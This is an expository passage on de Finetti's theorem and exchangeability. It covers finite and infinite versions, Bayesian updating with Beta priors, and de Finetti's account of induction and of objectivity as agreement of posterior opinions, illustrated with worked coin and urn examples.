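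The numbers ω₁, ω₂, ω₃, … determine an exchangeable opinion. After two heads, the next toss is either a head or a tail, so heads, heads, tails has probability ω₂ − ω₃. Heads, tails, tails has probability ω₁ − 2ω₂ + ω₃, and further subtractions give the probability of any longer sequence. For Anna, ω₂ is 0.37 and ω₃ is 0.234, so she gives heads, heads, tails a probability of 0.136. For Pólya's urn, ωₙ is 1/(n + 1), so the same sequence again has probability 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12.

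The proof uses the fact that ωₙ is the nth moment of F, meaning the average of θⁿ. Kirsch (2018), in *An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem*, gives a short modern version. Cubing the frequency of heads in N tosses and multiplying out gives 1/N³ times a sum of N³ products, each of three toss results scored 1 for heads or 0 for tails. If the three tosses are all different, the product is 1 exactly when all three are heads, so its expected value is ω₃. Products in which a toss repeats make up at most a fraction 3/N of the total, so the expected value of the cubed frequency approaches ω₃ as N grows. The same argument works for every other power. Because all the moments of the frequency converge, its distribution converges to an F whose moments are ω₁, ω₂, ω₃ and so on. The formula in the theorem then follows by algebra, since ω₂ − ω₃ is the average of θ² − θ³, which is θ²(1 − θ).

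In the urn proof, θ appears as the composition of an enormous urn made up of the person's own future observations. The moment proof shows which exchangeable opinions are possible. The variance of F, ω₂ − ω₁², can't be negative, so the probability of heads after one head, ω₂/ω₁, is never lower than ω₁. Someone whose opinion is exchangeable without limit therefore can't think that a head makes the next head less likely.

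Suppose Ben gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the first toss, but only 0.4 on the second if the first is heads. He treats tails the same way. He then gives two heads 0.2, two tails 0.2, and each of the mixed orders 0.3. His opinion about two tosses is exchangeable, and his prices are coherent. But ω₂ is 0.2, which is less than 0.25, so no F represents his opinion.

He could consistently think the order irrelevant for at most six tosses, because the variance of the number of heads in N tosses would be N/4 − N(N − 1)/20, which is negative when N is more than 6. His numbers exactly match those for drawing without replacement from an urn with three balls for heads and three for tails, which is empty after six draws.

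### Why the series must have no end

The theorem is false for a series that cannot continue. If somebody draws both balls, one after the other, from an urn with one white ball and one black ball, white-then-black and black-then-white each have probability 1/2, so the draws are exchangeable. If there were an F, the average of θ² under it would be zero because two whites are impossible, so all the weight would be on θ = 0. But two blacks are also impossible, so the average of (1 − θ)² would be zero too, and all the weight would be on θ = 1. Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, credit the example to the statistician Persi Diaconis, who published it in 1977.

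Exchangeable opinions without an F are not rare. An exchangeable opinion about two tosses has an F if and only if the probability of two heads times the probability of two tails is at least the square of the probability of heads then tails. If we plot these opinions in a triangle whose corners represent certainty of two heads, of two tails, and of one of each, those that fail this condition fill a third of the area.

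A finite exchangeable series has an exact description in terms of urns. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2023), in *Connecting classical finite exchangeability to quantum theory and indistinguishability*, cite Kendall's result that every such series is equivalent to drawing without replacement from an urn whose composition may be uncertain. The urn proof starts from this result and then takes a limit. Benavoli and colleagues also discuss a second exact description, which keeps the formula with θ but allows negative weights, and they note that de Finetti already knew of it. For the urn with two balls, a weight of 2 on θ = 1/2 and weights of −1/2 on θ = 0 and θ = 1 give the right probabilities. The probability of two whites, for instance, is 2 × 1/4 − 1/2 = 0. But nobody can have a degree of belief of −1/2, so these weights cannot serve as a prior.

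### How close a finite series comes

Nobody tosses a coin for ever. If the theorem needed a literally endless series, it would be of little use for real coins. Diaconis and David Freedman dealt with this problem in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980). They considered the first k trials of a series of n exchangeable trials, and asked how far the person's opinion about those k trials can be from the nearest mixture of the kind in de Finetti's formula. They measured the distance as twice the largest difference between the two probabilities for any event. If each trial has c possible outcomes, the distance is at most

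2ck/n

and if the number of possible outcomes is unlimited, it is at most k(k − 1)/n.

Suppose the bent coin will be tossed only 1,000 times, and a person thinks the order of the tosses is irrelevant. For the first ten tosses, c is 2, k is 10 and n is 1,000, so the distance is at most 0.04. Some F therefore gives every event concerning those ten tosses a probability within 0.02 of the person's own. With 10,000 tosses in total, the difference is at most 0.002. With only 100, the bound is 0.2, which is too loose to be of much use.

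The actual difference is often much smaller than the guarantee. If the person is certain that exactly 500 of the 1,000 tosses will be heads, putting all the weight on θ = 0.5 gives probabilities within about 0.0025 of the person's own for every event concerning the first ten tosses. But Diaconis and Freedman showed with examples that, in general, neither bound can be replaced by one that shrinks at a faster rate.

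Their proof compares draws with and without replacement, and the bound of k(k − 1)/n reflects the chance of drawing the same ball twice. Consider an urn with 365 balls, all different, and 23 draws. Without replacement, a repeat is impossible. With replacement, it has probability 0.507, by the calculation that people use for shared birthdays. So the two methods differ by about 0.5 on this event, although 23 is small compared with 365. (Gavalakis and colleagues define distance in the same way but print half of this bound, k(k − 1)/2n, when they state the theorem. The urn with one white and one black ball shows that the smaller number cannot be right. Every mixture gives two balls of the same colour a probability of at least 1/2, so the distance is at least 1, while k(k − 1)/2n is 0.5.)

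These results hold only for the early part of a longer series. The person who is certain of exactly 500 heads in 1,000 tosses gives that event probability 1. Independent tosses with a constant θ give it a probability of at most about 0.025, and so does any mixture of them. *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences* (2025) sets out the general contrast. For an infinite series, the highest probability that an exchangeable opinion can give an event equals the highest that independent trials with a constant distribution can give it. For a finite series, the two can be as far apart as they are in this example.

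To use de Finetti's formula for ten tosses, a person only needs to consider the order irrelevant in a much longer series, not an infinite one, and accept a small error.

### Beyond heads and tails

Edwin Hewitt and L. J. Savage extended the theorem in 1955 from yes-or-no trials to trials with much more general outcomes, such as measurements. For a die, θ becomes a list of six probabilities. For a measurement, it becomes a whole distribution, so F spreads its weight over distributions instead of numbers. Gavalakis and colleagues describe the geometric idea behind the proof. The average of two exchangeable opinions is also exchangeable, so the exchangeable opinions form a convex set, like a solid body without dents. Independent trials are its extreme points, or corners, and every point in the body is a weighted average of corners. Hewitt and Savage had to assume that the set of possible outcomes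 has a certain mathematical structure. The finite bounds don't need this assumption, which Diaconis and Freedman found curious.

Mathematicians are still improving the finite versions. *Finite version of the q-analogue of de Finetti's theorem* (2025) concerns a variant of exchangeability in which swapping two neighbouring results multiplies the probability by a fixed factor q instead of leaving it unchanged. In this variant the error shrinks like qⁿ, much faster than 1/n in the ordinary case.

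Gavalakis and colleagues review bounds on relative entropy, a stricter measure of how much two distributions differ. One that they had proved earlier is

(c − 1)k(k − 1) / [2(n − 1)(n − k + 1)]

For ten coin tosses out of 1,000, this is about 0.000045. Pinsker's inequality, which uses relative entropy to bound differences between probabilities, then shows that the probabilities of any event differ by at most 0.0048, about a quarter of the 1980 bound.

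The newest version also gives a useful bound for rare events. Knowing that two probabilities are within 0.02 of each other doesn't help when an event has probability 0.001. *Quantum de Finetti theorems for states and channels in any distance measure* (Ye, Bergh and Datta, 2026) instead bounds the ratio of the two probabilities. Its theorem covers quantum systems, with ordinary trials as a special case. For yes-or-no trials, some mixture gives every event in the first k of n trials at least 1 − 2k/n times the person's own probability, however small that probability is. Earlier bounds of this kind had an error that grew with k²/n. For the first 100 tosses out of 1,000, the earlier bound guaranteed only 0.6% of the person's probability, and the new one guarantees 80%.

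## How de Finetti explains learning from frequencies

Anna's probability of heads on toss 11 was 0.6 before the first toss and 0.639 after the tenth. If θ exists, 0.6 was a rough guess at its value, and the tosses improved the guess. De Finetti thought θ did not exist, so he described such changes differently in his Paris lectures of 1937.

### One opinion, before and after

In the lectures, a person like Anna holds a single opinion throughout. From the start, it includes a probability of heads on toss 11, and another for each possible record of the first ten tosses. Once she has seen those tosses, she switches from the first probability to the one for the record she saw. De Finetti insisted that this does not correct her initial opinion. She would be departing from that opinion if she kept her initial 0.6.

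The prices of two tickets show how this works. Before the first toss, Anna could have priced a ticket that pays $1 if the first ten tosses come out in exactly the order in which they later did. Her price would have been the average of 0.5¹⁰ and 0.7⁷ × 0.3³, which is 0.001600. If the ticket also requires heads at toss 11, her price falls to 0.001022. The second price divided by the first is 0.639. She could have worked out this figure for every possible count and written the results in a notebook, with 0.501 for no heads in ten, 0.639 for seven and 0.693 for ten. After the tosses, she only has to look up the right page. (This takes conditionalization for granted.)

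Anna also cannot expect the next toss to raise or lower her probability of heads on average. One head would take her from 0.6 to 0.617, and one tail would take her to 0.575. Weighted by her present probabilities for heads and tails, these average exactly 0.6. If she expected the next toss to raise her probability on average, she ought to have raised it already. In 1974 de Finetti wrote that prior and posterior probabilities do not differ in kind. Both are subjective, but they belong to different states of information.

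Anna can learn only because the tosses are dependent in her opinion, which doesn't mean that one toss physically affects another. Capotorti, Lad and Sanfilippo (2007) give a medical example in *Reassessing Accuracy Rates of Median Decisions*. Three specialists separately examine a worker's chest X-ray for asbestosis, a lung disease, without seeing each other's verdicts. The worker can claim damages if at least two of them find it. An earlier analysis had treated the verdicts as independent, given the true state of the lung, because no specialist influences another. Capotorti and colleagues object that nobody knows how often such specialists are right. If two of them find the disease in a lung that has it, an observer should become more confident that the third will too. They therefore treat the verdicts as exchangeable for a given state of the lung.

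### The updating formula and the Beta family

For an exchangeable opinion, a single formula fills the whole notebook. Suppose a person with mixing distribution F has seen r heads and s tails, n tosses in all. The probability of heads next is the probability of the record followed by a head, divided by the probability of the record:

P(heads next | r heads, s tails) = ∫₀¹ θʳ⁺¹(1 − θ)ˢ dF(θ) / ∫₀¹ θʳ(1 − θ)ˢ dF(θ)

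Let F* be the distribution that results from multiplying the weight F gives to each θ by θʳ(1 − θ)ˢ and rescaling so that the weights add up to 1. The fraction above is then ∫₀¹ θ dF*(θ), so the probability of heads on the next toss is the mean of F*. By the same division, a further run of u heads and v tails, in any given order, has probability ∫₀¹ θᵘ(1 − θ)ᵛ dF*(θ). The person's opinion about the remaining tosses is therefore exchangeable too, with F* in place of F. Updating after every toss gives the same result as updating once at the end.

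The multiplier θʳ(1 − θ)ˢ is greatest at θ = r/n, the observed frequency, and its peak sharpens as n grows. The ratio of the multipliers at Anna's two values is 2.3 after 7 heads in 10 tosses and about 3,700 after 70 heads in 100. After those 100 tosses, her probability of heads on the next toss is within 0.0001 of 0.7.

For most choices of F, somebody has to do the integrals by computer. Statisticians often choose F from the Beta family, for which the integrals reduce to adding and dividing. Beta(a, b), where a and b are positive numbers, spreads its weight over θ in proportion to

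θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹

Beta(1, 1) is flat, and Beta(3, 3) is a symmetrical hump centred on 0.5. The Beta(a, b) density is proportional to x^(a − 1)(1 − x)^(b − 1), whose integral from 0 to 1 is (a − 1)!(b − 1)!/(a + b − 1)! when a and b are whole numbers. Replacing a by a + 1 in that formula and dividing by the original gives the mean, a/(a + b), which also holds when a and b are not whole numbers.

Multiplying the expression by θʳ(1 − θ)ˢ just adds r to the first exponent and s to the second. So a person who starts with Beta(a, b) and sees r heads and s tails moves to Beta(a + r, b + s), and

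P(heads next | r heads, s tails) = (a + r)/(a + b + n)

This is a weighted average of the person's starting probability, a/(a + b), and the observed frequency, r/n. The starting probability has weight (a + b)/(a + b + n), so a + b measures, in tosses, how firmly the person holds the initial opinion. Someone who has handled many bent coins and found them all nearly fair might start from Beta(50, 50). Seven heads in ten tosses would raise this person's probability of heads only from 0.5 to 57/110, or about 0.518.

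Setting a = b = 1 gives the rule that de Finetti derived in 1928, (r + 1)/(n + 2), known as Laplace's rule of succession. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, it gives a probability of 8/12 for heads on the next toss, which is 2/12 of the way from the observed frequency of 0.7 back to the starting value of 0.5. The person's F is now Beta(8, 4), which peaks at 0.7 but is still wide. Because of that width, the probability of heads on both of the next two tosses is 8/12 × 9/13 = 0.462, whereas someone certain that θ = 2/3 would give 0.444. In an example from Serafino's *On the de Finetti's representation theorem* (2016), 46 heads in 100 tosses turn the flat distribution into a narrow Beta(47, 55), and the probability of heads on the next toss is 47/102, or 0.461.

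### The urn and the bent coin

All these formulas contain θ, and Anna seems to use them to choose between two hypotheses about her coin. De Finetti answered this in 1937 by comparing two cases. In the first, somebody draws balls, with replacement, from a sealed urn that holds ten balls, either five or seven of them white. If Anna gives each composition a probability of 0.5, her arithmetic is the same as before, and after 7 whites in 10 draws she expects white with probability 0.639. De Finetti allowed that she may speak of the probability of each composition here, because the number of white balls in the urn is an objective fact that anybody can check by opening the lid, so a bet on it could be settled.

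De Finetti wrote that the corresponding hypotheses for the bent coin have no objective meaning. Anna can bet on the next toss or on the number of heads in the next thousand, but no observation would ever settle a bet that θ is exactly 0.7. So he refused to carry the reasoning over from the urn by analogy. For the coin, the weights on θ are a way of writing down an opinion about tosses.

De Finetti thought that any concept is an empty word until people know how to check statements that contain it. The philosopher Suppes, in *Some Philosophical Reflections on de Finetti's Thought*, quotes the last chapter of de Finetti's lectures, which recalls that simultaneity seemed a perfectly clear idea until Einstein asked how anyone would verify it and answered with light signals.

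In *On the Probability Concept* (1933), de Finetti had already rejected the idea that θ is the frequency the tosses would approach if they went on for ever. People care about the first thousand trials, or the first thousand billion, and changing all those results wouldn't change the limit. He imagined a country whose infant mortality keeps falling towards zero. The limiting frequency of infant deaths is then zero, but a company that insures this year's babies can't base its premiums on zero. He concluded that the limiting frequency is neither necessary nor sufficient for any reasoning about probability.

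In 1974, de Finetti made the same contrast with two urns. The first is chosen at random from 1,000,001 urns, each holding a million balls, of which 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 1,000,000 are white, and balls are drawn from it with replacement. The second is Pólya's urn, which gains a ball of the drawn colour after each draw. After m whites in n draws, the probability that the next ball is white is (m + 1)/(n + 2), almost exactly for the first urn and exactly for the second. In the first urn, θ is the unknown proportion of white balls, which someone could check if the rules allowed it. In Pólya's urn, he called θ "mythical", because believing in it would mean imagining a second urn of fixed composition, hidden behind the visible one, that produces all the draws. The hidden urn's proportion of whites would have to match the one that the visible urn would approach after endless additions, by which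 time the visible urn would contain more balls than the world has atoms.

De Finetti thought this sillier than a picture demographers once used to explain mortality tables. In that picture, the Fates draw a ball for each person every year from an urn whose share of black balls grows with the person's age.

The argument refutes the claim that the formula proves θ is real, since the formula is exact for Pólya's urn and nobody believes in the hidden urn. It doesn't show that θ is always a fiction, because the sealed urns are counterexamples. Believers in chance would say that the bent coin is like a sealed urn, with its shape and the way it is thrown in place of the balls.

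### What he claimed about induction

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. Suppes quotes a late passage in which de Finetti says that Hume put the question correctly but that the long controversy since had been fruitless because it lacked a probabilistic framework. De Finetti also admired the Italian pragmatist Giovanni Vailati, for whom holding one belief instead of another means having different expectations about future experience. In the lectures, de Finetti wrote that "we only apply the notion of probability in order to make likely predictions".

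De Finetti could therefore restate Hume's question as one about predictions, namely why people who have seen 70% heads in a long run of tosses expect about 70% in the next run. The explanation is partly mathematical. Suppose that Ben thinks the order of the tosses is irrelevant, and that his F gives some weight to every interval between 0 and 1. After a long enough run, with r heads and s tails, the multiplier θʳ(1 − θ)ˢ will outweigh any differences in his initial weights, and his predictions will settle near the observed frequency. Ben would be incoherent if he kept his prices for long sequences but set conditional prices that did not follow from them.

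The rest of the explanation concerns the opinions people actually hold. People commonly think that order is irrelevant for coin tosses, draws from an urn and patients with the same disease, and they rarely rule out any frequency beforehand. De Finetti did not derive these opinions from logic, and he knew that a coherent person could hold others. For his marksman who improves with practice, the overall frequency of hits so far is a poor guide to the next shot.

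An exchangeable opinion need not follow the observed frequency. Serafino writes that the observed frequency will strongly guide the next prediction whatever the prior, but Anna's opinion is a counterexample. Suppose her coin had come up heads 600 times in 1,000. Her prior gives weight only to 0.5 and 0.7, and this record is about 11.6 times as probable under 0.5 as under 0.7. She would expect heads next with probability 0.516, which is further from 0.6 than her prediction after ten tosses. She gives a long-run frequency of 0.6 probability zero. The theorem allows this opinion, though it is a bad one to have about a bent coin.

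De Finetti proved that the expectation that past frequencies will continue follows from opinions of a common kind, and he claimed that someone who holds such opinions needs no unknown constant to explain it. He did not prove that people must have this expectation, and Hume's sceptic can still ask why anybody ought to hold the opinions behind it. De Finetti left that to judgement, but Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, argues that he expected the judgement to be rigorous and to take account of all the available information. Critics reply that the judgement of exchangeability itself depends on a belief in some stable tendency of the coin.

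His explanation also covers classical practice, where Clara estimates θ by the observed frequency and uses the estimate as her probability for later tosses. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, point out that de Finetti used the convergence of predictions to frequencies to show that her forecasts are permissible after a long run. After a short run, they can be reckless. If someone used the raw frequency r/n as their probability from the first toss onwards, and that toss landed heads, they would be certain that every later toss would too.

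### Starting from predictions

If only predictions matter, a statistician could write down the predictions first and never mention θ. Fortini and Petrone review the work of statisticians who do this. A rule that gives a probability for the next outcome after every possible record determines a complete opinion, because the probability of any sequence is the product of the successive predictions. Fortini and Petrone report a theorem that this opinion is exchangeable if and only if, at every stage, the prediction depends only on the counts and, given the record so far, any two values for the next two outcomes are equally probable in either order.

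The rule of succession gives heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads the same probability. After 7 heads and 3 tails, the first has probability 8/12 × 4/13 and the second 4/12 × 8/13. Suppose Ben thinks the order of tosses does not matter, but decides to say 0.5 until he has seen ten tosses and to go by the frequency from then on. If he has seen 6 heads in 9, he gives heads-then-tails a probability of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and tails-then-heads 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, which contradicts his view that the order does not matter. A person who thinks the order irrelevant therefore can't choose freely how fast to learn.

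Some simple rules determine F completely. Fortini and Petrone cite a result of Persi Diaconis and Donald Ylvisaker that F belongs to the Beta family if the prediction is a linear function of the observed frequency at every n. The logician W. E. Johnson had studied outcomes of three or more kinds, such as the faces of a die. Suppose that the rolls are exchangeable but not independent, every sequence is possible, and the probability of a six on the next roll depends only on the number of rolls so far, n, and the number of sixes among them, n₆. That probability must then be (α₆ + n₆)/(α + n), where α₆ is a positive constant and α is the sum of such constants over all six faces. If every constant is 1, someone who has seen 4 sixes in 12 rolls gives a six on the next roll a probability of 5/18.

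Predictions can also replace the posterior for θ. After 7 heads in 10, a computer can simulate toss 11 with an 8/12 probability of heads, update that probability, simulate toss 12, and continue for 10,000 tosses. It records the final frequency of heads and starts again. Over many runs, these frequencies almost exactly follow a Beta(8, 4) distribution, and about two thirds of them lie between 0.54 and 0.80. On this reading, uncertainty about θ is uncertainty about the tosses the person has not yet seen.

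Fortini and Petrone want to extend this reading to forecasting algorithms that produce a number with no statement of how uncertain it is. The Beta rule is itself a simple algorithm of this type:

new prediction = old prediction + (outcome − old prediction)/(a + b + n + 1)

With a = b = 1, a head after 7 heads in 10 tosses moves the prediction from 8/12 to 9/13. A programmer may prefer correction steps that shrink more slowly, so that recent outcomes count for more than early ones. The opinion is then no longer exchangeable. But if the programmer treats each prediction as a real probability for the next outcome, it still equals the average of the possible next predictions, as Anna's did. Fortini and Petrone explain that this is enough for the predictions and the frequencies to converge to the same limit, and for later outcomes to become approximately exchangeable. The algorithm therefore has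 an implied prior, which a statistician can use to calculate the algorithm's uncertainty.

They concede that it may be hard to build a model from predictions alone, especially if the outcomes must be exactly exchangeable. They also object less to θ than de Finetti did. They treat parameters as tools for predicting future observations from past ones, but accept that a parameter may have its own meaning and that inference about it is a core problem of statistics.

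## The claim that objectivity is agreement of posterior opinions

De Finetti's account of learning explains why one person, Anna, expects the frequency observed in a series of tosses to continue. But science also depends on Anna and Ben expecting nearly the same thing. People who believe in chance can say that the two agree because both are measuring θ. De Finetti had given up that explanation, so he needed another.

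De Finetti at first put little weight on agreement. Elliot (2019), in *On De Finetti's Philosophy of Probability*, discusses a 1931 passage about someone who believes eclipses cause wars. De Finetti wrote that once he kept only the logical and empirical parts of his own opinions, he had no reason to prefer his state of mind to the superstitious person's. Elliot takes this to mean that brute facts alone can't refute a belief, so we have to argue with the person who holds it.

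In the Paris lectures of 1937, de Finetti treated agreement as a psychological fact that needed explaining, and he explained it the same way he explained learning from frequencies. Most people think the order of the tosses is irrelevant and rule out no frequency, so after a long record the rest of their initial opinions matters little. He saw good psychological reasons for people to agree, but none that would make their agreement more than an agreement of subjective opinions. A dissenter with a coherent opinion was still entitled to it, however much evidence had come in.

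So in 1937 he explained agreement without yet using it to say what objectivity is.

### Decisions that suit people with different priors

In 1951, de Finetti used agreement to reconcile his view with classical statistics. Clara looks for conclusions that hold whatever the value of θ, and he proposed that she describe them as holding whatever anybody's opinion about θ. Her mathematics stays the same, but it now describes what people with conflicting priors can all accept. He called this a theory of "multisubjective" decisions. Bayes' theorem with a single prior covers the "unisubjective" case, where the decision belongs to one person or to several people with the same opinion. Clara's confidence interval already fits the new description, because everybody who accepts her model agrees on its 95% guarantee before seeing the data.

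His definition starts from a group of people who each have a prior. Each person averages a decision rule's expected loss over the possible states of the world, weighted by their own prior, and prefers the rule with the lowest average. One rule is better than another for the group if every member prefers it, and a rule is best if no other rule is better.

Suppose Anna and Ben face the sealed urn of ten balls, of which either five or seven are white. Anna gives each composition a probability of 0.5, while Ben gives seven whites only 0.2. They will see ten draws with replacement, and each must then declare the composition. A wrong answer costs $1. A sensible rule is to declare "seven" if the number of white draws reaches some threshold.

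| Declare "seven" from | Anna's expected loss | Ben's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 6 white draws | $0.264 | $0.332 |
| 7 white draws | $0.261 | $0.208 |
| 8 white draws | $0.336 | $0.167 |
| 9 white draws | $0.431 | $0.179 |

Anna and Ben both prefer a threshold of 7 to one of 6, and 8 to 9. Anna likes 7 best and Ben likes 8 best, so de Finetti's definition allows either and doesn't determine which to use. They would make different declarations only after exactly 7 white draws, which has a probability of 0.19 for Anna and 0.15 for Ben. With 100 draws, Anna's best threshold is 61 and Ben's is 62, so they would differ only after exactly 61 white draws, which each of them gives a probability of about 1%. If Ben used Anna's threshold, it would cost him about 4 cents on average with ten draws and 0.3 cents with a hundred.

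De Finetti relied on this effect. He wrote that the differences between people's conclusions become smaller as experience grows, so a rule that suits many people is often easy to find. But he called the effect "well known" and said it holds under "mild restrictions" on the priors, which he did not spell out.

The theory also depends on who belongs to the group. If every possible θ has someone in the group who is certain of it, then a rule is better for the group only if it has a lower expected loss at every θ. De Finetti regarded classical theory as this extreme case, in which every prior counts. He thought this made its guarantees weak, and that a narrower group could have stronger ones. For example, the factory inspector's gauge passes 1% of defective items and 90% of good ones. If everyone in the group thinks an item is at least as likely to be good as defective, they can all agree that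 an accepted item has at most a 1.1% probability of being defective. If one of them is certain that every item is defective, the group can't agree on any limit below 100%.

### From agreement to "effectual objectivity"

Critics of subjective probability objected that opinions are private, unlike science. L. J. Savage thought a theory of inference has to account for agreement. In his lecture *Subjective Probability and Statistical Practice*, published in 1962, he defined inference as how we find things out, and how we often come to hold "practically identical opinions" on the evidence. He included the inferences of detectives, historians and mathematicians looking for conjectures, few of whom have data resembling a long series of coin tosses.

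In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage accepted that his principles would not bring all honest people to agree, even if they communicated freely. This did not trouble him, and he thought some disagreements came from neither dishonesty nor bad reasoning. But in 1963, he and two psychologists claimed that enough data would force people with very different priors but reasonably open minds into arbitrarily close agreement about future observations.

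The American biostatistician Jerome Cornfield connected agreement to objectivity in a 1967 paper on Bayes' theorem, which de Finetti quoted at length in 1974. Cornfield, who admitted that he had once objected to subjective probability, was replying to Fisher's demand that an outcome lead to a unique conclusion. He argued that anyone who accepts probability as a degree of belief has to drop this demand, because people may draw different conclusions from a small body of data. With enough data, however, they will compute "essentially the same" posterior probabilities even from quite different priors. Cornfield wrote that this fact expresses the objectivity of science mathematically.

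De Finetti agreed. He thought that people who mourned the loss of perfect objectivity had lost only an illusion and had gained an "effectual objectivity", the degree of objectivity that science can reach with human senses and minds.

This is a bolder claim than Cornfield's, because agreement can be the mathematical expression of something without being the thing itself. De Finetti offered effectual objectivity as a replacement for the old kind, and he did not treat agreement as a sign of anything further. He had denied in 1937 that agreement meant anything beyond itself, and he never withdrew this. The change in 1974 was that he now thought agreement of opinions deserved to be called objectivity.

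De Finetti also argued that refusing to state a prior does not make anyone more objective. He used a result of Abraham Wald, the founder of statistical decision theory. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. Wald showed that, under technical conditions that de Finetti left out, the admissible rules are those that somebody with some prior would choose. So a statistician who refuses to state a prior either uses an inadmissible rule or acts on the prior of an unknown person, whom de Finetti called "Mr Somebody".

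We can work out Mr Somebody's opinion for one of Clara's rules, which was to declare that the coin favours heads only after 9 or 10 heads in ten tosses. Suppose that θ is either 0.5 or 0.7 and that the two mistakes are equally bad. The rule is then best for somebody whose prior weight on 0.5 is between 0.84 and 0.93. Clara can reply that she thinks a false alarm is worse than a missed bend. A smaller weight on 0.5 would then justify her rule, but she would have to say how much worse a false alarm is, which is also a judgement.

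Dennis Lindley, a British subjectivist whom de Finetti quoted in the same paper, was more cautious than Cornfield. In one of Lindley's examples, a traveller lowers the probability that snow has blocked a mountain pass after a friend reports that the local authority has taken steps to keep it clear. Lindley remarked that nothing in the argument makes agreement inevitable, but that people can often reach it in practice if they have enough evidence. De Finetti quoted this with approval, three pages after endorsing Cornfield's stronger statement. He also mentioned that people can come closer to agreement without new data, by working out what their probabilities imply for other events and revising them when they don't believe the implications.

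### Objectivism and objectivity

De Finetti denied that objective probability exists but still wanted objectivity. Dawid (2018), in *Bruno de Finetti's Objectivity*, distinguishes objectivity from objectivism, the view that probability is a feature of the external world. De Finetti rejected objectivism. He also rejected objective Bayesian methods, because they try to eliminate personal judgement. For him, objectivity was a standard for the person assessing probabilities, who should take full account of what they know about the world and aim to describe it well. Dawid quotes a 1962 remark in which de Finetti said he had no difficulty in letting a comparison of past probabilities with actual events influence his later judgement, even though no fact can prove or disprove a belief.

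Elliot finds the same attitude in de Finetti's treatise, where he warns against two kinds of superficiality: thinking that anything goes because the judgement is subjective, and thinking that a standard procedure can save the effort of judging. De Finetti wanted Anna to take responsibility for the number she arrived at. In 1974 he described subjectivity, practised without self-deception, as the closest possible approximation to objectivity. He also thought some probabilities were more subjective than others. For example, he considered it less subjective to treat spins of a single coin as exchangeable than to treat mixed spins of two people's coins that way.

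This objectivity does not require a second person, so it can differ from agreement. If Anna and Ben both misread the same faulty record, they may agree closely and both assess the coin badly. If only Anna has noticed that somebody swapped the coin after toss 50, her probability may be different from everyone else's and better. De Finetti cared about both objectivity in this sense and agreement, but did not say how they are related. His scoring rules apply to each person separately, whether or not people agree.

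Another objection to de Finetti is that coherence alone allows absurd opinions. Elliot quotes the philosopher Jon Williamson, an objective Bayesian, who says that on the strictly subjective view a person may rationally be confident that the moon is made of blue cheese, as long as they are equally confident that the opposite is false. Elliot answers that de Finetti meant his theory as a logic, not as a complete theory of rationality, and that we don't fault deductive logic when a valid deduction concludes that the moon is made of cheese.

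This is a good defence of the calculus, but it relies more on the claim about agreement. If the logic allows the blue-cheese opinion, something else has to explain why astronomers don't hold it, and Cornfield answers that their data would overwhelm it. For the bent coin with 7 heads in ten tosses, Williamson wants a rule that gives everyone with that information the same number now, whereas Cornfield promises only that their numbers will be close after many more tosses.

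Elliot adds that both sides take objectivity to mean that a procedure gives the same result whoever carries it out, but apply it to different things. De Finetti applies it to the statement that Anna's probability is 0.639, which anybody could check by offering her bets, while Williamson applies it to the choice of 0.639 itself.

Albanese (2026), in *Constructive Probability*, defends subjectivism in another way. He writes that exchangeability makes coherence look objective, because the law of large numbers becomes a theorem about the person's own opinion. He is right that this makes the assumptions visible, but the theorem concerns one opinion at a time. Anna is certain that the frequency of heads will settle at either 0.5 or 0.7, while somebody with a flat prior is certain that it will settle somewhere but gives those two exact values probability zero. Both satisfy the theorem but disagree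 completely about where the frequency will settle.

### What the claim has to say

None of these writers stated the claim about agreement precisely enough to test, because they left open who has to agree, on what evidence, about what, and how closely.

Posterior opinions don't agree for every choice of priors, so Cornfield's "quite different" priors can't include every prior. Anna's prior rules out a range of frequencies. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, she gives heads a probability of 0.516, while somebody with a flat prior gives it 0.600. Further tosses at the same frequency would widen the gap. Savage's reasonably open minds and de Finetti's mild restrictions point to the condition that nobody should rule out a range of frequencies in advance.

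People also have to agree about how the data bear on the question. Dawid imagines many students taking many examinations, and asks for the probability that one student, Thomas, will fail Statistics. Suppose Thomas has failed 10% of his other papers, 40% of the other students have failed Statistics, and the overall failure rate is 20%. One person might say 10% and another 40%. A third might add the first two rates and subtract the overall rate, which gives 30%. All three have the same records, and more records of the same kind need not make them agree. So the claim requires people to share both a judgement of exchangeability and the whole record. If only one of two travellers hears the friend's news about the pass, they have no reason to agree.

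Cornfield wrote about posterior probabilities of hypotheses. If Ben keeps the weights he had for the urn and applies them to the coin, then after 7 heads in ten tosses he gives θ = 0.7 a weight of 0.363, while Anna gives it 0.695. Their probabilities for heads on toss 11 are much closer, at 0.573 and 0.639. De Finetti held that nobody could ever settle a bet on θ, so by his own standards the claim should concern future tosses. It should also cover sequences of tosses, because people can agree about the next toss and disagree about longer sequences. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, somebody with a flat prior and somebody certain that θ = 0.5 both give heads on the next toss a probability of 0.5. For ten heads in a row, the first gives about 0.0015 and the second about 0.0010, so the first would pay about 50% more for a ticket on that event.

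How close two posterior opinions need to be depends on the decision. If Ben's probability of heads is 0.573 and Anna's is 0.639, Ben would gladly sell a ticket that pays $1 on heads for 60 cents, and Anna would gladly buy it. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, both would price the ticket at 70.0 cents, and neither would expect to gain much from trading with the other. A theorem about infinitely many tosses can show that the gap between their opinions shrinks to zero, but it doesn't show that the gap is small after the tosses people have actually seen.

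The claim is that two people will come to agree closely if they have coherent opinions, both regard a long series of trials as exchangeable, give some weight to every range of frequencies, and update by conditionalization on the same record. After enough trials, their probabilities for the next outcome, and for any run of later outcomes of a given length, would differ by less than any tolerance chosen in advance. Cornfield and de Finetti needed this to be true, and needed the number of trials to be one that scientists can reach. Even if both were true, it would not follow that such agreement is all the objectivity science can have, as de Finetti also claimed.

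## Does exchangeability replace the unknown probability?

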